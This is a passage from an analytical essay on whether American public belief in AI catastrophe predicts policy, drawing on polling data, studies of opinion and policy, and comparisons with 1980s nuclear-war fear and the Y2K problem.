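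Pew Research Center has a longer series on general feelings about AI. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and, SmarterArticles reports, 52% by mid-2026. Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022 (38%) and August 2023 (52%), although the blog describes it as steady. OpenAI had just released ChatGPT, so millions of people were trying the technology while the news covered it heavily, and the poll can't separate the effects of use and coverage. The figure has since stayed close to half, whether news coverage was heavy or light. General unease seems to have risen with the news and then stayed high, whereas fear of extinction fell and then rose again.

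YouGov has also asked about the possibility that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race, and 41% were concerned. Adding that figure to the table would make it look as if opinion had changed by several points when it had not.

National totals can also hide groups changing in opposite directions or by different amounts. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Since liberals are roughly a quarter of American adults, their change alone would raise the national figure by about five points. The comparison covers three years, so much of the rise may have come before September.

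Liberals and conservatives did not move together, as they should have if only the amount of coverage mattered. The split looks more like the pattern Brulle and his colleagues found for climate change, with each side following its own politicians. YouGov found a similar division over AI's risks in general after the surge, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling them very serious. But the two groups read and watch different outlets, so a researcher would need to count coverage separately for each group before ruling out the media as an explanation.

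No published study appears to have tested whether AI coverage leads or follows belief in AI catastrophe, and the data would not yet support one. Our World in Data, a research publication, notes that comparable long-run opinion data on AI are rare. It tracks two YouGov questions, one on job automation and one on whether robots will surpass human intelligence, but neither is about extinction. YouGov updates each question twice a year, so even 24 readings would take 12 years, and the surveys would miss a scare that came and went between two readings.

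### Experiments with headlines

Researchers can use experiments to test whether coverage can change belief, rather than wait for decades of polls. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They randomly assigned respondents to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms to society, or its benefits. They then asked respondents how worried they were about various risks.

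Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it. Respondents were randomly assigned headlines, so their greater concern can't be why they saw them. Comparing news and polls over time can't rule that out. The headlines did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, although critics of extinction warnings had feared they would. Respondents were generally much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

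The experiments show that news coverage could affect belief, but not how much of the belief measured in polls comes from the news. Everyone in an experiment reads the headline and answers questions soon afterwards. In ordinary life, people skip stories, forget them, or hear the president call the danger a hoax the same evening. A clear effect in an experiment could therefore amount to only a percentage point or two in a national poll.

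People may also respond less to a warning they have heard before. That would fit the Harvard talk, where newcomers to the arguments changed their estimates most. Americans had been reading about extinction from AI since at least the spring of 2023, so by the surge of September 2026 the public may have already accepted or dismissed the warning.

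## What studies of opinion and policy have found

Polls on AI catastrophe don't go back far enough to show whether governments follow them. Political scientists have much longer records for other issues, and forecasters can use their results as a starting estimate. In the United States, policy moves with public opinion more often than against it, but it often doesn't move at all. Most proposals with majority support have still not become policy four years later.

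### When opinion changes, does policy follow?

A simple way to study the link between public opinion and policy is to find an issue on which opinion changed and check whether policy changed in the same direction. *Affluence and Influence* (Gilens, 2012) gives the example of checking whether the space program's budget falls when public support for spending on space exploration falls over a period of years.

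Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in public opinion with changes in policy in the United States from 1935 to 1979. They found 357 significant shifts in Americans' policy preferences and allowed about a year for policy to respond. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases and in the opposite direction in 22%. It did not change in 33%, and the remaining 2% were unclear. Among the cases in which policy clearly changed, it moved with opinion 66% of the time.

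Later writers usually quote the two-thirds figure, which counts only cases in which policy changed. A forecaster doesn't know in advance whether policy will change, so the 43% figure, which covers all cases, is more useful. If opinion had no connection with policy, the changes would have gone each way about equally often, and policy would have moved in the same direction as opinion in roughly 32% of all cases. Knowing which way opinion had moved therefore raises the estimated chance of a change in that direction from about 32% to 43%, a modest improvement.

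Policy most closely matched large, lasting changes of opinion on salient issues. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion was often a proximate cause of policy, and that it affected policy more than policy affected it. They also warned against assuming that the government responds to the public on every issue.

The main weakness of this design is that something else may have moved both opinion and policy. Later work by the same two researchers supports that worry. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, in *What Moves Public Opinion?*, found that the content of television news accounted for much of the change in Americans' policy preferences from one survey to the next. News commentators, experts and popular presidents all moved opinion. If a popular president persuades the public to want a bill and then signs it, a study of this kind will show policy following opinion.

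The method also can't assess a steady majority, such as the 62% in the Reuters/Ipsos polls of voters, because it counts only changes in opinion.

### The national mood

*Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson, 1995) treated public opinion as the electorate's overall preference for more liberal or more conservative policy, rather than following one issue at a time. Stimson had built an index of this "mood" from many survey questions. A single index makes sense because preferences on different issues tend to rise and fall together. For example, Wlezien (1995) found in *The Public as Thermostat* that average public support for five kinds of social spending had a correlation of 0.97 with the mood index.

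Stimson and his colleagues then scored how liberal policy was in the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court. They found that policy in each institution responded to changes in mood, though to different degrees. They described two ways this can happen. Voters can elect different people, who then pass different laws, or officials already in office can see which way opinion is moving and adjust before the next election. The researchers called the second way rational anticipation.

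Polls are more useful to forecasters when politicians respond to shifts in public opinion before an election, because a poll could then signal a policy change while the same people are still in office. If opinion affects policy only through elections, a forecaster can ignore the polls and wait for the election results.

However, the mood index is too general to be much use on a single issue. Wlezien thought it unclear what the index represented. A liberal mood should mean more regulation overall, but a forecaster can't use it to predict whether Congress will write rules for frontier AI or spend its time on health insurance. AI may become more closely tied to the national mood if liberals and conservatives keep moving apart on it, but so far few Americans think either party would handle it better.

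### The public as a thermostat

Public demand for a policy can fall because the government has supplied it. Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when the room is warm enough. Polls that ask whether the government should do "more" or "less" measure a relative preference, the gap between the policy people want and the policy they have:

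R(t) = P\*(t) − P(t).

P\* is the preferred level of policy, P is the actual level and t is the year. If politicians respond to the gap, then

P(t+1) − P(t) = g × R(t) + other influences.

The number g measures how responsive the government is. A government with a g of 0 ignores the public, and one with a g of 1 closes the whole gap within a year. Wlezien tested the public's side of this relationship in his article, and Soroka and Wlezien (2010) examined both sides in *Degrees of Democracy*.

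Suppose someone could score the strictness of AI safety rules from 0 to 100. The public wants a score of 60, the current rules score 40, and g is 0.5. In year 4, an accident raises the public's preferred score to 80.

| Year | Preferred level | Actual level | Demand for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| 4 | 80 | 57.5 | 22.5 |

Demand for more regulation drops by three-quarters between years 1 and 3, although nobody has changed their mind about how strict the rules should be. A journalist might mistakenly report that the public had lost interest in AI safety. The government responds to the public every year, but a researcher who compared the two right-hand columns for those years would find that policy became stricter as demand fell, and might conclude that the government was defying the public.

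Wlezien tested how public support for spending responded to changes in American budgets from 1977 to 1991, using surveys that asked whether the country was spending too little, too much or about the right amount. He measured net support for more spending as the share who said "too little" minus the share who said "too much". For every 1% that Congress added to the defense budget after inflation, net support fell by 2.7 points. For five social programs taken together, it fell by only 0.18 points.

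When he matched each social program to its own budget, he found a clear effect only for welfare. He suggested that people hear about the defense budget, and about cuts to "social programs" in general, but seldom learn how much Congress gave any one program. Soroka and Wlezien explain in the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) that television and newspaper coverage gives the public a good signal of the direction of national policy. If so, a little-known state law on AI would not reduce demand for regulation, but a well-publicized accord might, even if companies changed very little.

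The defense result rests on only 15 yearly observations. The public's preferred level of spending can't be observed directly, so Wlezien had to estimate changes in it from Americans' answers to other survey questions, such as how much they disliked the Soviet Union. Budgets also suit the model unusually well because Congress sets them every year in dollars, and AI rules have no such unit.

Even with good data, a steady poll result can hide a change in what the public wants. American welfare spending has grown while demand for more of it has stayed fairly level. Wlezien and Soroka (2019), in *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending*, point out that if rising spending reduces demand for more, as the model assumes, something else must have been increasing that demand. The amount of spending people wanted was apparently rising along with the budget.

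*The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, 2021) found that a version of the thermostat model fits issues that divide the parties, since people can guess the direction of policy from who is in power. It does not fit issues that divide people along other lines, or long cultural shifts. While neither party is closely identified with the AI issue, voters can infer little from a change of president about whether AI policy is becoming stricter.

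### Whose opinions count

A government can appear to follow ordinary voters while it is following wealthy people or lobbyists who want the same thing. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, tried to separate these influences. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favored a specific policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of income, recorded which side the major interest groups took, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

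Gilens and Page found that Americans got a policy change only about 30% of the time when a narrow majority favored it, and about 43% of the time when 80% did. The preferences of middle-income people seemed to influence policy when considered alone, with a coefficient of 0.64. When the same model also included the affluent and interest groups, that coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence. Journalists went further and called the United States an oligarchy.

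The critics' main reply is that the data can't separate the influence of the two income groups, because the groups mostly want the same things. Across the 1,779 proposals, middle-income and affluent support correlated at 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir (2015) generated artificial data with the corrected correlation, gave middle-income opinion a true coefficient of about 0.4, and analyzed the data much as Gilens and Page had. In more than a fifth of his trials, the estimated effect was essentially zero.

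*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, examined policy proposals on which affluent and middle-income people disagreed. Majorities of the two groups took the same side on 89.6% of the proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times. The affluent had a clearer advantage when they wanted a change. Proposals that only they favored passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for proposals that only the middle-income group favored.

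Peter Enns and Martin Gilens disagree about how much such differences matter. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns showed that the middle class and the affluent also tend to agree on which proposals they like most, so policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens objected in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle class to see the policies they strongly favored adopted. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data, and that equal success for the middle class would have changed about 20 outcomes in more than two decades.

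Enns returned to the dispute in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026). To separate the groups, Gilens had often studied only proposals on which their support differed by more than ten points. Enns argues that this choice produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears in the combined data.

In an invented example, proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do are adopted 35% of the time when 30% of the poor favor them and 45% of the time when 50% do. Proposals that the affluent like less than the poor do are adopted 25% of the time when 50% of the poor favor them and 35% of the time when 70% do. In each set, more support among the poor goes with more adoption. But if the two sets are pooled, with equal numbers of proposals in each of the four combinations, the adoption rate is 35% whether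 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favor, so their views seem to make no difference.

Politicians who cared only about the affluent could have produced these numbers, which therefore don't prove that anyone listened to the poor. Politicians who cared about everyone could also have produced them, if the proposals in the first set were easier to pass for some other reason. Enns accepts that data of this kind can't settle which group has more influence. When he analyzed the public as a whole, policy change followed its preferences, even after he controlled for the positions of interest groups.

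The dispute matters less to forecasters than to democratic theorists, because forecasters can use the adoption rates without knowing whose support led to adoption. The table combines figures from Bashir and from Branham and colleagues.

| Who favored the change | Share that happened within four years |
|---|---|
| All 1,779 proposals | 33% |
| Neither a middle-income nor an affluent majority | 23% |
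| Only a middle-income majority | 26% |
| Only an affluent majority | 37% |
| Majorities of both | About 40% |
| At least 80% of middle-income people | 47% |
| At least 80% of affluent people | 52% |

The 40% figure is not in either paper but follows from their other figures. Proposals that both groups favored were 17 percentage points more likely to succeed than proposals that neither favored, but about six in ten of the proposals both favored still failed. This is status quo bias, the tendency of a political system to leave things as they are even when most people want a change. American institutions make it easier to block a law than to pass one. This affects the affluent too, who failed to get nearly half of the changes that 80% of them wanted.

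Opinion also leaves most of the variation in policy outcomes unexplained. Gilens and Page's full model, which included interest groups as well as both income groups, accounted for only 7.4% of it. The model had no measure of what party leaders wanted. Grossmann and Isaac (2022) later added one to the data in *Political Parties and Interest Groups in Unequal Public Influence on Policy Adoption*.

The number of cases also overstates the evidence, because some cases concern the same policy. Bashir found at least nine questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement, which were each counted as a separate victory for the wealthy.

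### Evidence from the states

Researchers can compare up to fifty American state governments facing the same issue. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips used national surveys to estimate each state's support for 39 policies in areas such as abortion, health care, education and law enforcement. States where a policy was more popular were much more likely to have it, but policy matched majority opinion in the state only about half the time.

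Both findings can be true at once. Suppose 55% of people support a law in one state, 65% in another and 75% in a third, and states pass the law only when support reaches 70%. Policy is responsive, since the state with the most support has the law, but it is congruent with majority opinion in only one of the three states.

Lax and Phillips found that state policy matched majority opinion more often on salient issues, and in states with professional legislatures or term limits. Their study compares states at one point in time, so it can't show that opinion changed before policy did. A state may have both liberal laws and liberal voters because of events decades earlier.

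In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (2018), Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw used data on US states from 1936 to 2014 and found that states with more liberal publics later adopted more liberal policies. Policy adjusted only slightly each year, so large changes took many years. Their book *Dynamic Democracy* (2022) develops this account further.

A state that closed 5% of the remaining gap between its policy and its voters' wishes each year would close about 19% of the original gap in four years and need more than 13 years to close half. A study that stopped after four years, as Gilens and Page's did, would miss most of this adjustment, as would someone who read a poll and expected policy to change before the next election.

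Changes in party control accounted for only a fraction of the policy response to opinion in Caughey and Warshaw's data. Much of that response seems to have come from officials who adapted while in office. A forecaster who already knows which party governs may therefore still learn something from opinion, though perhaps only about the next decade. Like the studies of national mood, this one measured general liberalism, so it is weak evidence of how fast states act on a new danger.

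### The selection problem

Nearly all these studies depend on polls, and pollsters ask about subjects that are already in the news, where voters are most likely to have a view and politicians are most likely to worry about it. Paul Burstein has long warned that this makes government look more responsive than it is. In his book *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress*, he argues for sampling policies first and then looking for public opinion on them.

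Suppose Congress considers 100 proposals. Pollsters ask about the 20 best known, and Congress does what the majority wants on 12. Most people have no opinion on the other 80, and Congress does what a majority would have wanted on 28 of them. Researchers who rely on polls will report a match of 60%, although the figure for all 100 proposals is 40%.

Some of the bias may be in the opposite direction. Pollsters keep asking about popular ideas on which Congress has failed to act, and each new poll can add another failure to the data. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, has argued that policies often have support in polls "well before they become law", as with marijuana legalization, term limits and universal health insurance, and that the same is happening with AI safety. Congress has enacted neither term limits for its members nor universal health insurance, despite years of majority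 support.

AI does not fit neatly into Burstein's argument. Pollsters ask about it constantly, as they do about the issues on which government responds most to opinion. But when voters have to choose their top issues, few choose AI, which makes it more like the many proposals that pollsters ignore. The published studies probably overstate how closely policy on frontier AI will follow opinion, unless AI becomes a leading issue for voters.

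### Wanting a policy and expecting a disaster

A larger obstacle to applying these studies to AI catastrophe is that almost all of them measured whether people wanted a policy, such as more defense spending or legal abortion. A poll on extinction measures what people think might happen, which doesn't always match what they want done. The findings apply to a change in belief only if it also changes which policies people want.

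By a rough calculation, a ten-point rise in catastrophe belief might go with an increase of only two or three points in a bill's chance of success over four years. Suppose that half of the new believers newly support the bill, so that support for it rises by five points. In Gilens and Page's data, the success rate rose from about 30% for narrow majorities to 43% for majorities of 80%, which is roughly half a point for each extra point of support. This estimate assumes that the link between support and success is causal, which the critics of these studies have good reason to doubt.

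The closest thing to a test of a belief about danger is Wlezien's work on defense, where feeling threatened quickly turned into demand for a policy. He used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a sign of how threatened they felt. When net dislike rose by one point, net support for more defense spending rose by 0.66 points that year and another 0.60 the next.

But people can dislike a country without thinking it will probably destroy theirs. Military spending was also an obvious remedy for Americans who feared the Soviet Union, and Congress voted on it every year. There is no remedy that most people who fear AI agree on, and Congress can go years without voting on one.

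### What carries over to AI

These studies suggest a starting estimate for a forecaster who knows only that about 80% of the public favors a specific federal measure: it has about a 45% chance of happening within four years. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 14% a year, or 3% in eleven weeks, so the lack of a federal law in the eleven weeks after Politico's September poll does not show that Congress was ignoring the public.

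She should then adjust for salience. Page and Shapiro found that opinion and policy matched most closely on salient issues, and Lax and Phillips found the same in the states. Most voters still rank AI low, which is a reason to go below 45%. An accident or an election that made AI a leading issue would be a reason to go higher.

A forecaster should also allow for slow effects, because even where state governments responded reliably to their voters, large policy changes took many years. For someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years, a government that eventually does what the public wants may act too late. A forecast also needs a deadline, since the odds that Congress will act by the end of 2027 can be very different from the odds that it will act by 2040.

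Polls on a specific measure deserve more weight than polls on a general worry. The proposals in Gilens and Page's data were specific enough to check whether they happened, and Lax and Phillips found that state policy followed opinion on the particular policy even after accounting for other influences. The statement "AI could destroy humanity" is not about any particular measure. "Government should regulate AI" is a little better, but people who agree with it may want anything from a jobs program to a ban. The best evidence is a poll that presents the arguments for and against an actual bill, but even that can mislead. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 two weeks after the most balanced poll on it found a majority in favor.

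## Comparing AI with earlier fears of catastrophe

Pollsters have measured fear of other disasters, which is closer to belief in AI catastrophe than a policy preference is. For two of these fears, nuclear war in the 1980s and the Year 2000 computer problem (Y2K), we can compare the polls with what governments did. People who feared nuclear war organized, and the United States eventually signed a treaty, though writers disagree about how much the fear contributed to it. Officials started work on Y2K before most of the public had noticed the danger.

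### Fear of nuclear war

Between 1944 and the late 1970s, pollsters asked Americans about 200 times whether they expected another world war, usually within a stated number of years. Mueller's *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* found that these expectations rose and fell with Cold War activity, which he measured by systematically coding the content of published texts. His result fits both the media explanation and the common-cause explanation, because published texts reflect both events and publicity.

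Later readings show how far these expectations could move:

| Date | Belief | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1983 | The chance of a world war within ten years is 50% or higher | 52% |
| 1989 | The same | 29% |
| 1991 | The United States is likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years | 28% |
| 1998 | The same | 37% |

The first two figures appear in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, an economics paper that used Gallup's polls, and the other two come directly from Gallup. In response to other questions from the early 1980s, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. Both groups seem less worried than Gallup's respondents, since a lifetime is usually much longer than ten years.

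Some people who feared nuclear war also behaved accordingly. The economics paper found that in telephone surveys from April and October 1990, people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving money, as one would expect if they doubted they would live to spend it. Pessimistic people may also save less for other reasons. Still, none of the AI polls described so far includes a comparable check on behavior.

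The fear also became attached to one demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, made this call in 1980. Her Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign won majority public support and a place in the Democrats' presidential platform, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. National polls usually found about 70% in favor. In November 1982, nine states voted on advisory measures for a freeze, and all but Arizona approved them. California's measure passed by just 52% to 48%, so months of argument there may have reduced support.

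The House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. In May 1983 it passed one by 278 to 149, but the text did not bind the president, and later that month the House voted money for a new long-range missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. By some accounts, the freeze movement had grown larger than the protests against the Vietnam War, but it had produced only agenda activity in Congress, the lowest level of the policy ladder.

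The president went further, though slowly. In May 1982 Ronald Reagan promised not to undercut SALT II, an arms treaty that the Senate had never approved, as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. That promise resembles a voluntary commitment. Talks on long-range weapons opened a month later. In December 1987 the two countries signed a binding agreement, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers and let each side inspect the other's sites.

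Between 1983 and 1989, the share of people who thought world war was at least an even chance fell by 23 points, so the treaty probably came while fear was declining. A forecaster who took falling fear to mean falling pressure on the government would have predicted no treaty. Better relations between the two countries probably both calmed the public and made the treaty possible, which fits the common-cause answer. Fear could still be a leading indicator if policy takes years to respond, but forecasters couldn't use it to predict when the response will come without knowing the length of the delay.

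Policy also influenced belief. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* traces the public's anxiety to the Reagan administration's nuclear buildup and its loose talk of nuclear war. The late 1990s provide a smaller example of policy failing to follow belief. In 1998, the year India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, 37% of Americans thought nuclear war likely, up nine points from 1991. Yet in October 1999 the Senate voted down a treaty to ban nuclear tests.

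### Why the United States negotiated

The best evidence that the public influenced American policy concerns protest rather than polls. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) studied when the United States was willing to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War. He found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of decisions to seek arms control, based on a statistical analysis with several explanatory variables and supporting case studies. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) looked at less direct links.

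White House documents also show that the freeze campaign worried Reagan's staff a great deal, and that advisers proposed presenting him as a peacemaker who supported arms control. They may have wanted only to improve his image, but a president who has told voters that he wants talks damages his standing if he then refuses to hold them.

In other accounts, the 1987 treaty came about mainly because Soviet policy changed. Reagan had offered in November 1981 to give up medium-range missiles if the Soviets dismantled theirs, and they refused. The 1987 treaty was based on much the same exchange. By then Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union, and he had accepted intrusive inspections and dropped his demand that a deal include limits on Reagan's missile-defense program. If these accounts are right, American policy on these missiles hardly changed, and American opinion can't explain the change in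 Soviet policy.

Reagan's own views are the third possible explanation. He had long disliked nuclear weapons, and the political scientist Beth Fischer dates a change in his approach to January 1984, when he began to stress that the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in avoiding war. Gorbachev did not take power until March 1985, so he can't have caused that change. Public pressure could have, because Reagan faced an election that November. He won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the nuclear freeze.

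These accounts partly explain different outcomes. Knopf's result is about the decision to seek talks, while the Soviet account is about why one set of talks succeeded. Both could be right, in which case a forecaster in 1983 would have learned more from the size of the marches and the health of the Soviet leader than from the share of Americans who expected a war.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it, according to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012). Researchers knew the date in advance, so they could survey people before and after the broadcast, which is seldom possible with a news event.

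*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports random national telephone surveys taken before and after the broadcast that evening. The surveys found little sign of the public turn against the arms race that many people had expected the film to cause. Psychologists who also questioned people before and after the broadcast reported larger effects. They found changes in how much nuclear war mattered to people, how likely they thought it was, and whether they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activity.

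Both results could be correct, because most of the polls asked about government policies while the psychologists also asked about feelings and expectations. The film may have changed how people imagined nuclear war but not what they wanted the government to do. If the same is true of AI, a month of frightening news could raise belief in catastrophe without changing support for any particular bill.

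The psychologists found many of the same changes in people who had not watched the film as in those who had, and concluded that the publicity and controversy around it had contributed. That would make it hard to measure the film's effect by comparing viewers with non-viewers, since both groups had heard about it. The changes could also have had other causes. Physics World's *The Day After 35 years later* notes that the United States began to deploy new missiles in West Germany at about the same time.

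The film may not have made war seem more likely. Powell, in a master's thesis, finds that expectation of war peaked in 1982 and was already falling when ABC showed the film. Powell also describes Diamond and Bachman's research on high school students, which separated "nuclear concern", meaning frequent worry, from "nuclear despair", the belief that annihilation is likely. The two followed different patterns in the surveys, which is another reason to treat questions about concern and likelihood separately.

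Reagan, who had power over nuclear policy, saw the film at Camp David about a month before the broadcast. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, credits the film and its aftermath with making the world safer for a while, but Reagan's diary supports only part of this. According to Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*, he wrote that the film "left me greatly depressed", but the lesson he drew, which he could have written before seeing it, was that the country had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war.

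### The Year 2000 problem

Many computers stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power grids and air traffic control might fail. The table lists Gallup's figures for people who expected "major problems" alongside the main federal actions. The polling comes from Gallup's *Most Americans Calm And Collected* (1998) and Gallup (1999). Most of the government record comes from *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

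| Date | Expected major problems | Had heard "a great deal" | Federal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1996 | – | – | First congressional hearing |
| February 1997 | – | – | GAO puts Y2K on its list of high-risk problems |
| February 1998 | – | – | President Clinton creates a council to oversee repairs |
| June 1998 | 48% | – | – |
| October 1998 | – | – | Congress provides $3.35 billion and passes a law to help companies share information |
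| December 1998 | 34% | 39% | – |
| March 1999 | 21% | 56% | 13 of 24 major departments and agencies meet the deadline for repairs |
| July 1999 | – | – | Congress limits lawsuits over Y2K failures |
| August 1999 | 11% | 64% | – |
| November 1999 | 12% | 70% | – |
| December 1999 | 7% | 67% | 99.9% of the government's critical systems are ready |

Officials acted on Y2K before the public became alarmed about it. *The Year We Noticed Y2K* (McCullagh, 1998) reports that two years after the first hearing, Y2K was still a story for trade publications and half-empty hearing rooms. Most of America was "barely waking up" to it in the autumn of 1998, according to *Y(awn)2K?* (Los Angeles Times, 1999). Gallup has no reading from before June 1998, so nobody can prove that the public was calm in 1996, but people could hardly have been alarmed about a problem they had not heard of.

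The pressure to act on Y2K came from inside government. In the summer of 1996, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan suggested putting one person in charge, and two House members repeated the request a year later, according to GCN's *Hill calls for 2000 czar* (1997). Representative Stephen Horn issued report cards in July 1996 that failed many agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ready for Y2K, Lawmaker Says* (1999). In November 1997, Senator Robert Bennett wrote to Clinton about the lack of leadership and introduced a bill to make companies disclose how ready they were. The threat of that bill led the financial regulator to redouble its efforts, according to a U.S. Senate committee report. Clinton signed *Executive Order 13073* (1998) three months after Bennett's letter.

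Congress provided money to deal with the Y2K computer bug in October 1998, four months after 48% of the public had told Gallup that they expected major problems. That sequence fits the view that public belief is a leading indicator of policy, and public concern may have made the vote easier. But the president's Y2K council had already existed for eight months, and the White House budget office had been publishing agencies' progress since 1997. Anyone following the hearings would have had earlier warning of the spending than the polls provided.

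The federal government also acted at every level of the ladder except perhaps the second. It held over 100 hearings in four years, required agencies to buy only equipment that could handle the new date or that suppliers could fix, and made the slowest agencies report every month. The reporting requirement was a kind of enforcement, though only on the government itself.

Y2K does not fit easily with the simplest version of the media explanation, in which belief rises with coverage. Between December 1998 and December 1999, the share of Americans who had heard a great deal about the bug rose from 39% to 67%, while the share expecting major problems fell from 34% to 7%. *Millennium Madness! Y2K?* (Ford, Steward and Bacus, 2003) counted articles in five newspapers over 1999. The number dipped from June to October and peaked in December, when the share expecting major problems was lowest. The count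 included stories about the new millennium as well as the bug, so it is only a rough guide to coverage of the danger.

The media explanation is stronger when it accounts for what the stories said. Metroactive (1999) argued that opinion had followed the coverage, with worst-case stories spreading around the time of the 34% reading. By August 1999, Gallup (1999) found widespread confidence in the preparations of government and large companies. People may have heard more about Y2K because they were hearing that engineers had fixed it. A researcher who counted articles about AI extinction without reading them could similarly mistake reassuring coverage for alarm.

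Success in reducing the danger creates a further problem for anyone using belief to predict policy. Take an invented example of a woman who thinks that the bug has a 60% chance of causing major problems if nobody repairs the computers and a 5% chance if they do. In 1998 she gives the repairs a 20% chance of being finished in time, so her overall estimate is

0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 60 = 49%.

A year later she gives them a 90% chance, and her estimate falls to 10.5%, though she thinks the bug is just as dangerous as before. A pollster would record a loss of fear when she had gained confidence in the government. AI polls could show the same pattern after a strong safety law, unless they ask what would happen if companies went largely unimpeded, as the survey at the Harvard talk did.

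The wording of questions also affected answers about Y2K. In the December 1999 poll in which 7% expected major problems, 34% thought that banking or accounting systems would fail. Both figures had fallen sharply over the year, but the share who told Gallup, when asked specifically, that they had stockpiled food and water or planned to do so rose from 26% to 42%.

The United States spent roughly $100 billion on Y2K, according to media estimates in *Public response to Y2K* (2003), but Quiggin (2005) sets out objections to the view that this effort was necessary. Two of them are that software has always had bugs and that organizations had long since learned to live with them. Governments can evidently act on expert warnings without waiting for the public, but the case doesn't show that they can tell good warnings from exaggerated ones.

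### The same four items for each case

| | Nuclear war in the 1980s | Y2K |
|---|---|---|
| Level of belief | 52% put the chance of world war within ten years at 50% or higher in late 1983 | 48% expected major problems in June 1998, and 7% in December 1999 |
| Timing against coverage | Expectations had long moved with Cold War activity. Studies of *The Day After* disagree about its effect | Belief fell as people heard more about the problem |
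| Policy result | Agenda activity in Congress by 1983, then a binding treaty with inspections in 1987 | Hearings from 1996, then binding laws, spending and supervision of agencies |
| Channel | Protest and electoral worry probably encouraged talks. Soviet concessions helped produce the treaty | Experts, auditors and a few determined members of Congress |

Two famous cases can't show how often fear of disaster leads governments to act. Writers remember these cases partly because governments acted, so a fair count would also include fears that passed without government attention.

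### How AI differs

Governments owned the nuclear weapons and many of the computers affected by Y2K. Reagan could agree to scrap missiles without regulating a private industry, and Clinton could order his own agencies to repair their systems. Private companies build frontier AI, so any binding rule would have to restrain companies that can spend money opposing it. Y2K is therefore a poor guide to how quickly Congress will regulate AI companies, but still a fair guide to who might start the process.

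People could also picture the earlier disasters more easily. Americans had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and *The Day After* showed similar destruction in Kansas. With Y2K, an engineer could set a computer's clock forward and watch it fail. No comparable test exists for human extinction from AI, and people who accept that AI is dangerous disagree about how the disaster would happen. Legislators who want to wait for proof can therefore justify delay more easily than they could in 1997.

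Y2K also had a fixed date. The White House budget office told GAO that this made Y2K much simpler than other computer problems, such as security, where the threat keeps changing. Congress knew that a repair finished in February 2000 would be too late. AI has no agreed date, so each session of Congress can leave the problem to the next without clearly missing a deadline.

AI differs most from the nuclear case in who is giving the warnings. In the 1980s, freeze campaigners opposed the administration that was building the weapons, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies have themselves called for a slower pace. This could speed up legislation by weakening the usual opposition from industry, and Congress moved quickly on Y2K when industry wanted help. But the Y2K laws protected companies, for example by limiting lawsuits against them, while an AI safety law would expose them to penalties.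 Executives who favor caution in general may fight a particular bill once they see what it would cost them.

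## Counting policy changes in the AI record, 2023 to August 2026

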